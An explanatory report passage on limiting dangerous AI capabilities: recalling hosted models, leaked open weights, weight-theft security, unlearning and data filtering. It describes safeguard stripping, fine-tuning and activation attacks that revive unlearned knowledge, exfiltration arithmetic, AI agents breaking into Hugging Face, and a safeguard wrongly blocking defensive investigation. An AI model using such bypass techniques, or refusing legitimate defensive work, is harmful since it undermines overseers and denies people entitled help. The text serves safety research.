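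Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the Bloomberg reporters Ghaffary and Eastland describe a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, noted that the company would cooperate with officials on standards for later models.

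The case shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off within hours, even after the public has started using it, but not that the government was right to do so. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including several of its own older models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Moonshot had published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If the results are correct, the order took away very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic wanted its product back, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge its side. Ghaffary and Eastland also report doubts that export controls can legally regulate access to a model at all.

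The shutdown was also much broader than the order. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreigners in its records. To revoke access selectively, a developer has to know a lot about its customers beforehand, and many customers may not want to share that information.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

The developer of an open-weight model gives up nearly all these tools when it publishes the weights. A company that hosts the model can still log requests and ban customers, but a banned customer can download the same weights and run them elsewhere. The developer can still set licence terms, request takedowns and release updates, but none of these gives it control over copies that people already have.

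A licence is a set of promises about how the user will behave. Under the terms for Gemma 3, Google can end a user's permission, and the user must then delete every copy. Google can sue a user who doesn't, if it can find them, but the file keeps working in the meantime. A takedown request removes the weights from one website, but anyone who has downloaded them can post them on another. Users install updates to ordinary software because they want the faults fixed, but someone who downloaded a model because it will help with malware has no reason to replace it with a version that won't.

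Removing the safeguards has become easy. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports how the Financial Times tested altered models with Alice, an AI safety group, in May 2026. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model then responded on topics that the original refused to discuss. The maker of a free tool for removing safeguards claimed that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment.

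The test showed that the altered models would answer, but not that their answers were good enough to help someone cause harm. The weakness extends beyond two companies. In August researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Some models hardly need altering. Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance, The Decoder reported.

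The permanence of a download also has advantages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the provider of an open model can't change or withdraw it once someone relies on it. Fable 5's customers did not have this protection. Users of open models can also keep their data on their own machines, and researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI does in some of its safety work.

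### How long a hosted-only control lasts

When a new capability first appears in a hosted model, the developer can monitor its use. Monitoring remains a meaningful control until someone publishes an open model with the same capability, so it lasts at most as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

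Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger than the index shows. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers put more effort into raising scores on public ones. Leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include unreleased models.

AISI's July estimate covers only cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2, a model that Zhipu released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier on a set of 70 separate tasks. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the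 separate tasks because it has fewer of them. The results also don't show whether a model that stalls partway lacks the hacking skill or the ability to keep up a long plan.

The gap between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the joint government test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a newer estimate, dated 16 October, that the best open model is six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. Neither group's cyber estimate applies to biology.

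Suppose a company releases a hosted model on 1 January with a new ability to find flaws in software, and published models take six months to match it. The company's monitoring restricts who can use the ability until about 1 July. After that, anyone it bans can download a comparable model. If the company withdraws its own model on 1 March, people lose the ability for about four months. Distillation could shorten that period.

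Cost won't necessarily deter attackers once an open model has caught up with closed ones. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of the simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equivalent help. How much they gain depends on how fast they work. A bank that installs repairs within weeks can do a lot in six months, but a hospital that replaces its machines every ten years may get very little done. Repairs can also give attackers information. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Firefox's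 developers had published those fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

### Leaked and stolen weights

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023, when open models were much weaker. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

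Meta sent takedown requests, and GitHub removed a program people had used to download the weights, but copies kept circulating. Within weeks a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of such a loosely controlled release. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

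The leak came from someone with access, so better security on Meta's own computers might not have prevented it. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers posted a version of a model that Mistral hadn't published. That copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace where a leaked copy came from but doesn't let the company recall it.

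Nobody has publicly traced a major attack to the leaked LLaMA weights. That is mildly reassuring about the models of 2023, though an attack would be hard to trace to a model running on a private machine. A deliberate theft could be worse, because a spy agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret. The developer might keep monitoring its own customers for months without knowing that someone else was running the model unmonitored.

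The best chance of control is before the weights get out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold weights. It proposes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that developers couldn't yet reach the highest level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

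Existing commitments fall well short of that level. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 aims to stop most non-state attackers but doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to protect weights until they securely delete or publish them. It exempts a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

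Anthropic's standard includes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits work because the weights are much larger than the answers the model sends to customers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 125 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, copying takes about 23 days, which gives the company a chance to notice the theft and cut the connection. It can still serve customers, because ten million answers a day at 4 kilobytes each need less than half a megabyte a second. But the limit doesn't stop an employee who walks out with a disk, and a thief can compress the file or use several connections.

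### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights. The letter compares them with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many American government systems. More than 70 companies signed it. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend despite selling mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

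The signatories had reason to think the government might act. The blogger thezvi, a critic of open weights, interpreted the letter in *AI #179 Part 2* as a response to a possible ban on Chinese open models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and thought their concern was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

The companies accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny exposes flaws. They also point out that closed models can be breached or misused.

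A good example supports their case for defenders. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude models, the safeguards misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open models instead. Developers of closed models could partly solve this problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But Hugging Face had no time to apply to such a programme during an emergency, and many smaller organisations would never qualify.

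Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. He disagreed that open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that it seemed "at least as likely" that they would make this harder. So far the evidence on built-in safeguards supports his view, since the Waterloo researchers defeated every one they tested. But researchers could discover these failures, and can work on better safeguards, partly because they had access to the weights. Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, one of the signatories, sells the chips used to run open ones.

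The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, had already proposed a middle course in 2024, when it advised the government to monitor open weights before restricting them. Officials would compare their findings with set thresholds, based on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The NTIA wrote its report under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan that July directed the government to encourage open models and assigned the NTIA to help small businesses adopt them.

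Some of this monitoring continues at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which tests open models after their release. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model when it came out, though they were well below those of the strongest closed American models. The government does not seem to have announced what test result would lead it to restrict open weights, which was the other half of the NTIA's advice. Meanwhile, it promotes open weights through the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative.

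Restrictions would also be hard to target. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open models are now Chinese. An American ban on publishing weights would leave those models online, and a ban on using them would mostly affect companies that obey the law. Hedlin wants the United States to pay for safer open models instead, partly because he thinks China would take a proposal for joint safety standards more seriously if both countries had models that the standards covered. This could give companies a safer option, but attackers could still use the other models.

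Legislators have so far found it easier to regulate models that can be switched off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in the summer, would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers on request or in a crisis. As thezvi notes, the bill applies only to hosted models. Under the NTIA's method, CAISI gets its results for open models after the models are published, which is late. Tests of hosted models could give earlier warning, since they show roughly what an open model may be able to do in about half a year. A developer of open models could respond by holding back its next release, but the American government has little power to make a Chinese developer do so.

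## Removing knowledge from a trained model

A developer can't recall published weights, but it can change them before publishing them. If it could delete the dangerous knowledge first, it would matter much less who downloaded or stole a copy. Unlearning attempts this by changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers have become good at changing a model's answers this way, but tests since 2024 suggest that the knowledge behind the answers mostly stays in the weights.

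### What counts as forgetting

Computer scientists began studying unlearning about a decade ago, largely because privacy laws let people ask companies to erase their data, and a company may already have trained a model on it. The strictest standard is exact unlearning, in which the result matches a model that never saw the data. Write *A*(*D*) for the model that training produces from data *D*, *F* for the part to forget, and *U* for the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning requires

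*U*(*A*(*D*)) = *A*(*D* without *F*),

allowing for the random choices that make any two training runs differ. A developer can always meet this standard by retraining without *F*. That means paying for the whole training run again, and someone would first have to find everything that belongs in *F*.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes approximate unlearning as requiring only that the model's outputs be statistically similar to those of the retrained model. Nearly all unlearning of large language models is approximate. If the target is weapons knowledge, even *F* is vague, because nobody can list every page from which a model learned virology. Developers instead use a forget set, a sample of texts on the subject, and a retain set, a sample of what the model should still handle well.

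Two models can give similar outputs and still hold different information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose history had gone differently and the year was 1949. If the weights after unlearning would then be predictably different, they still contain the answer. In symbols, where *Y* is the answer and θ the trained weights, removal means

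*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0.

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, someone who studies the weights can do no better than guess. The definition only makes sense for facts that people can't work out from other facts, so it suits dates better than skills.

### Three ways to unlearn

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training, like distillation, adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for giving the actual next word too little probability. Gradient ascent adjusts them to increase that penalty on texts from the forget set.

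The penalty has no upper limit, however. It is 4.6 for a word to which the model gives a 1% chance, and 9.2 at 0.01%. The algorithm can always gain by pushing further, and it soon damages the model's ability to write anything. Developers therefore usually add ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −*L*(forget) + α × *L*(retain),

where *L* is the usual penalty and α sets how strongly to protect everything else. This version is called gradient difference.

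Preference-based methods avoid the runaway. Developers often teach refusals by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the model learns to favour the first. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the rejected side and puts the forget texts there. Its loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β),

where *r* is the probability the model now gives a text, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. The loss approaches zero as *r* does, so the pressure fades once the text has become unlikely. If β is 1, the pressure starts out equal to that of gradient ascent. By the time the text is a hundred times less likely than before, it has fallen to about 2% of that.

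Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal signals instead of its answers. Each layer of a model turns a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two terms:

forget term = average over forget texts of Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²

retain term = average over retain texts of Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

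loss = forget term + α × retain term

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations for word *t* at a chosen layer, *h*₀(*t*) is the same list in the original model, *u* is a random direction chosen before training, and *c* sets how far to push along it. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists. The forget term pulls the activations for dangerous texts towards one meaningless target, and the retain term keeps the activations for other texts at their original values.

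Suppose each list had only two numbers. A word in a virology paper gives (3, 1), and the random target is (0, 6), so the squared distance is 9 + 25 = 34. Training moves the activations to (0.5, 5.5), which reduces the squared distance to 0.5. If the activations for a word in a recipe drift from (2, 4) to (2.5, 4), the retain term is 0.25. With α at 100, this adds 25 to the loss, so training strongly pushes them back. After training, the later layers receive much the same noise for every word of a dangerous text, and the model can't answer questions about it.

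### A test of dangerous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues, who developed RMU, also built the field's standard test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced this test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The team announced 4,157 questions, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset. Of these, 1,273 cover biology and 1,987 cover cybersecurity, which leaves 408 for chemistry.

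Because publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help people build one, the team wrote questions about topics close to the dangerous knowledge, such as its precursors and components, and removed anything sensitive or subject to export control. They warned that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. They thought a low score meant that the model probably lacked the knowledge.

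Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. RMU and similar methods bring a model close to that while barely changing its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that such a low score is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. Their original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. RMU reduced this to 29.9% and NPO to 29.5%. They also used DPO to train a copy to refuse such questions, which isn't meant to delete knowledge. That copy had the lowest score of the three, 27.9%, even though they counted whichever option the model rated most likely and ignored any refusal.

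A near-chance score therefore shows only that the model doesn't choose the right letter when asked in the usual way. Researchers still use WMDP as a benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares a new method with RMU by their WMDP and MMLU scores.

### Does the knowledge come back?

Researchers use a relearning test to check whether knowledge is still in the weights. They train the unlearned model further and see how easily the knowledge returns. If they train it on the forgotten facts and it then recites them, it is hard to tell whether the model recovered the facts or learned them again.

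Deeb and Roger got round this by splitting the facts. In each test, they took 785 questions whose answers don't help with one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of the answers. They then retrained it on 628 of the questions and tested it on the other 157. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the 157 must come from information that was already in the model.

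The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. They counted only runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. For facts the model had learned in its original training, accuracy on the 157 questions recovered after retraining to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

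That ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because random guessing would score 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovered model at 88% of that would score about 53%. It would have regained 28 of the 35 percentage points between chance and the original score, or about four-fifths.

Two checks support the interpretation. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for made-up people. A model that had never seen any of them reached only 31% accuracy after training on the others, so learning some birthdays helped little in guessing the rest. In the second, they deliberately hid knowledge in a model. They taught it birthdays by training only half its layers, then suppressed the answers by training only the other half, so the layers that held the knowledge didn't change. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining soon brought it back to 83%.

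Two of the three methods worked better when the model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning. The recovery rate after unlearning was under 35%, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Facts that a model learns late may be easier to remove. Many unlearning studies use such facts, often about fictional authors, so their results may look better than they would for knowledge from the original training.

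Łucki and colleagues used even less material, fine-tuning their models on ten examples unrelated to the test questions. The RMU model's biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, almost the original 64.4%. The NPO model reached 52.7%, and the model trained to refuse reached 57.0%. With a thousand unrelated examples, all three recovered completely.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison from this period in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model, saved 65 versions, and tried 11 attacks on each. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or activations. The table gives biology scores and conversation quality (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the best version from each of five methods.

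| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

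The other three methods ended at 64% or 65% after tampering. Fine-tuning, the most effective attack, could undo the leading methods within 16 adjustments of the weights. Only tamper attack resistance withstood the attacks, but the resulting model could hardly hold a conversation, so the protection had little practical value.

Some of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning used biology papers, so part of the recovery may be new learning. The two earlier studies make it unlikely that new learning explains most of the recovery. All three studies used models with seven or eight billion weights, far smaller than the leading models, and none measured whether the recovered knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack.

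### Why the knowledge returns

Most researchers now think that the usual methods suppress access to knowledge but leave it in the weights. Small changes can reverse these methods, which is good evidence for this view. Łucki and colleagues traced RMU's effect to 0.9% of the model's weights, and removing those weights raised the biology score to 54%. They could also restore the full score without changing any weights, by cancelling a particular pattern in the activations while the model ran. Neither change could have recovered the answers if RMU had erased them.

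Lee and colleagues ran a neater experiment with small models they had trained themselves. One model learned English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", learned only English. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on texts in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, which is close to perfect by the standard of approximate unlearning. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened when the skill to forget was multiplication and division.

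This result is a problem for more than the methods of 2024. A training algorithm that scores a model by its outputs stops changing the model once the outputs are acceptable, and changing a small part of the model is usually enough to reach that point. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about gradient ascent. According to the paper, gradient ascent takes the model along a new path that leaves most of its internal structure intact, rather than retracing the path by which it learned. The survey, which covers work up to the middle of 2026, found no method whose results match those of retraining without the data.

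### Slowing an attacker down

If a developer cannot delete knowledge from a model, they might still make relearning it too slow to be worthwhile. Several papers from 2024 and 2025 reported success with methods designed to do this. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) retested these methods while varying the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

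The results depended heavily on that setting. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine unlearning methods were still below 60% on the biology questions when the test stopped after about 510 steps. One of them, tamper attack resistance, had risen only from 29% to 31%, and a researcher who tried only this rate would have called it very robust. At the highest rate, all nine passed 60% after an average of 20 to 66 steps. An ordinary Llama model, which started at 48%, needed ten steps. Someone who wants the knowledge back will try more than one setting, so a test at only one setting is weak evidence of security.

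Rosati and colleagues then built a stronger defence and worked out its limits. Training changes a model's weights in steps that reduce its error, and the more sharply the error curves as the weights change, the shorter a safe step must be. In the simplest case, the best step length is 1/*L*, where *L* measures the curvature. A defender can increase *L* enormously by enlarging some of the weights and adding layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. Long steps then overshoot and wreck the model, while short ones are too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. In their tests, when the defence was strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model before recovering the knowledge.

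But an attacker who understands the defence can spread the steepness over more layers. If the defender has raised the largest stretching factor in any layer to *M*, an attacker who multiplies the number of layers by *k* can reduce it to

*M*^(1/*k*).

With *M* at a million, doubling the number of layers reduces it to a thousand, and tripling the number reduces it to a hundred. The resources the attacker needs grow only in proportion to *k*. On a small model, undoing the strongest version of the defence took about ten times as many weights, but the time per training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, the same attack works on any defence that relies on making training slow. They don't rule out other kinds of defence.

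They still think such methods are useful for preventing companies from accidentally removing safeguards. But their own method blocks all fine-tuning, including the kind that makes open models useful. It increases a determined attacker's conversion time *C* by some factor, which doesn't help if nobody can see what the attacker's machine is doing.

### Newer methods and their limits

Researchers have continued to propose sturdier methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the fragility in terms of a model's activations. These vary mostly along a few dominant directions that many texts share, and only a little along thousands of minor ones. Unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions, which relearning restores first. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning reverses in a given direction is about

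1 − exp(−*a* × σ² × *T*),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *a* is a constant. By the time relearning has restored 95% of a dominant direction, it has restored only about 3% of one with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) ignores the dominant directions when it computes the loss. The test split the facts as Deeb and Roger had. The best combination of techniques cut the biology score from 64% to 22.8%, and relearning raised it only to 26.4%, about what guessing would give. The cybersecurity score started at 57.6% and ended at 31.6%. The MMLU score fell by less than one point. If other researchers confirm this, it is a large improvement on anything from 2024.

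MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. Added to RMU alone, it lowered the biology score after relearning from 49.8% to 48.7%. Most of the gain came from CIR, a 2025 technique that filters the weight adjustments. Without MCU, CIR lowered the best method's score after relearning from 58.8% to 29.7%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test jailbreaks or quantisation. Quantisation, a common way of shrinking a model by storing its weights less precisely, can also revive lost knowledge. They warn developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. The history of tamper attack resistance is a good reason to wait until someone else has attacked the method before relying on it.

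Other recent papers report more modest results. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO but falls short of retraining. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method got a combined score of 0.97 for forgetting and usefulness in one test, compared with 0.43 for RMU, but that it is also weakened by relearning. Both papers tested relearning on facts about fictional authors, and Deeb and Roger's birthday result suggests that such facts are the easier kind to remove.

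### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

Lee and colleagues found a way round the problem in the same oracle experiment. As well as the bilingual model, they had trained a model with random starting weights to copy the oracle's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The copy had no old weights in which Korean could survive, so it received only the oracle's behaviour.

The same approach works without an oracle. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning, which makes the model act as if the knowledge were gone, and then distils that model (the teacher) into a new one (the student). The suppressed knowledge doesn't appear in the teacher's answers, so the student doesn't learn it. But the student's quality is limited by the teacher's. In the arithmetic test, the unlearning method RMU had damaged skills it was meant to preserve, and the student trained on the RMU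 model was less robust than the others.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

starting weights = (1 − *m*) × unlearned weights + *m* × random noise.

They then trained this damaged copy on the unlearned model's outputs until it worked again. A larger *m* destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. In the language and arithmetic tests, the strongest settings produced a model as robust as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing. The method also needed labels on only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

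For a model that cost $200 million to train, 60% to 80% of the training cost would be $120 million to $160 million, assuming costs scale in the same way. Few developers would pay that for safety alone. But many already distil their large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning the large model first would add little to their costs.

The evidence is also more limited for realistic knowledge. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used a Google model with about two billion weights and were able to repair it on only 0.015% as much text as its original training used. Relearning became slower, but the MMLU score fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They expect a developer with more computing power and the original data to do better, which is plausible but untested at that scale. Even complete removal wouldn't stop someone who has the missing documents from teaching them to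 the model or pasting them into a prompt.

### Where unlearning still helps

Unlearning is much more useful when the developer keeps the weights private. A customer of a hosted model can normally change only the prompt. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised RMU's score from 26% to 34%, while tampering raised it to 57%. Li and colleagues proposed RMU with closed models in mind and reported that it withstood the prompt attacks they tried.

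That protection is incomplete. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% by placing a prefix before the questions. Finding the prefix required access to the model's internals, which customers don't have, but other researchers have got past RMU through ordinary conversation. But a developer that hosts the model can see such attempts and change the model when one succeeds.

Unlearning also combines well with classifiers that screen requests. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, and a model that has unlearned the subject gives useful answers to only one in five of those. Over 100 attempts, unlearning reduces the chance of at least one useful answer from about 63% to about 18%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but a prompt that unlocks one answer may unlock the rest.

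Removing knowledge also hurts people who need it for legitimate work, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders study the same flaws as attackers. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved researchers, much as Anthropic divided access between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Shankar and colleagues consider suppression enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, because the harm is in the output. They say that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which no current method provides. That requirement seems right for published weights but too strict for a hosted model, where unlearning is one of several barriers and the developer can repair it.

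Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can undo unlearning because it gives an attacker much of the access that published weights would. Li and colleagues suggested that the provider could run unlearning again after the customer's training, before serving the model. Harmless fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning by accident, so a developer that updates a model every few weeks has to repeat the relearning tests each time. These precautions don't help if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then restore the knowledge as easily as if the developer had published them.

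## Keeping knowledge out of a model from the start

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge, and the usual methods hide that knowledge without deleting it. If a developer instead keeps the subject out of the training data, the model never learns it, and anyone who wants the finished model to know the subject has to teach it. This usually takes longer than recovering hidden knowledge, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean showed.

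The disadvantage of filtering is that the developer has to decide before training what to leave out. If unlearning goes badly, the developer can try again on the original model, but correcting a bad filter requires another training run.

### Filtering whole documents

Data filtering removes documents on a subject before training, so the model never learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights that they trained from scratch. They targeted the biology in WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge that unlearning researchers use.

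The filter has two stages. An AI model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed without further screening, and more than 90% did. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, then checked the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed hazardous. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

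The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and discarded about 5% there. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some text more than once. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

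Testing what the models knew about biology was harder, because some answers to WMDP's multiple-choice questions can be guessed from the options. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. (This also makes scores in unlearning studies harder to interpret.) O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

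For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, to the unfiltered model. Che and colleagues had tested the same method under the name representation rerouting. It worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody changed the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood.

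That attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. All four of their attack runs also used the same learning rate, a setting that made a big difference when Rosati and colleagues retested the unlearning methods. A better-tuned attack might have needed far fewer steps.

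### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. A model can also learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

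Their classifier marks each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" might refer to an infection or to malware. Training then uses the usual penalty with a switch added:

penalty = − Σ *m* × log *p*(next token, given the tokens before it),

where *m* is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words but gets no credit for predicting them. In a stricter version, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

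With the stricter token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams but only slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology. When the researchers asked ordinary health questions, one filtered model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

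A model that gives nonsensical answers about medicine could still be dangerous, so Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions. The strictly token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered other questions normally. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

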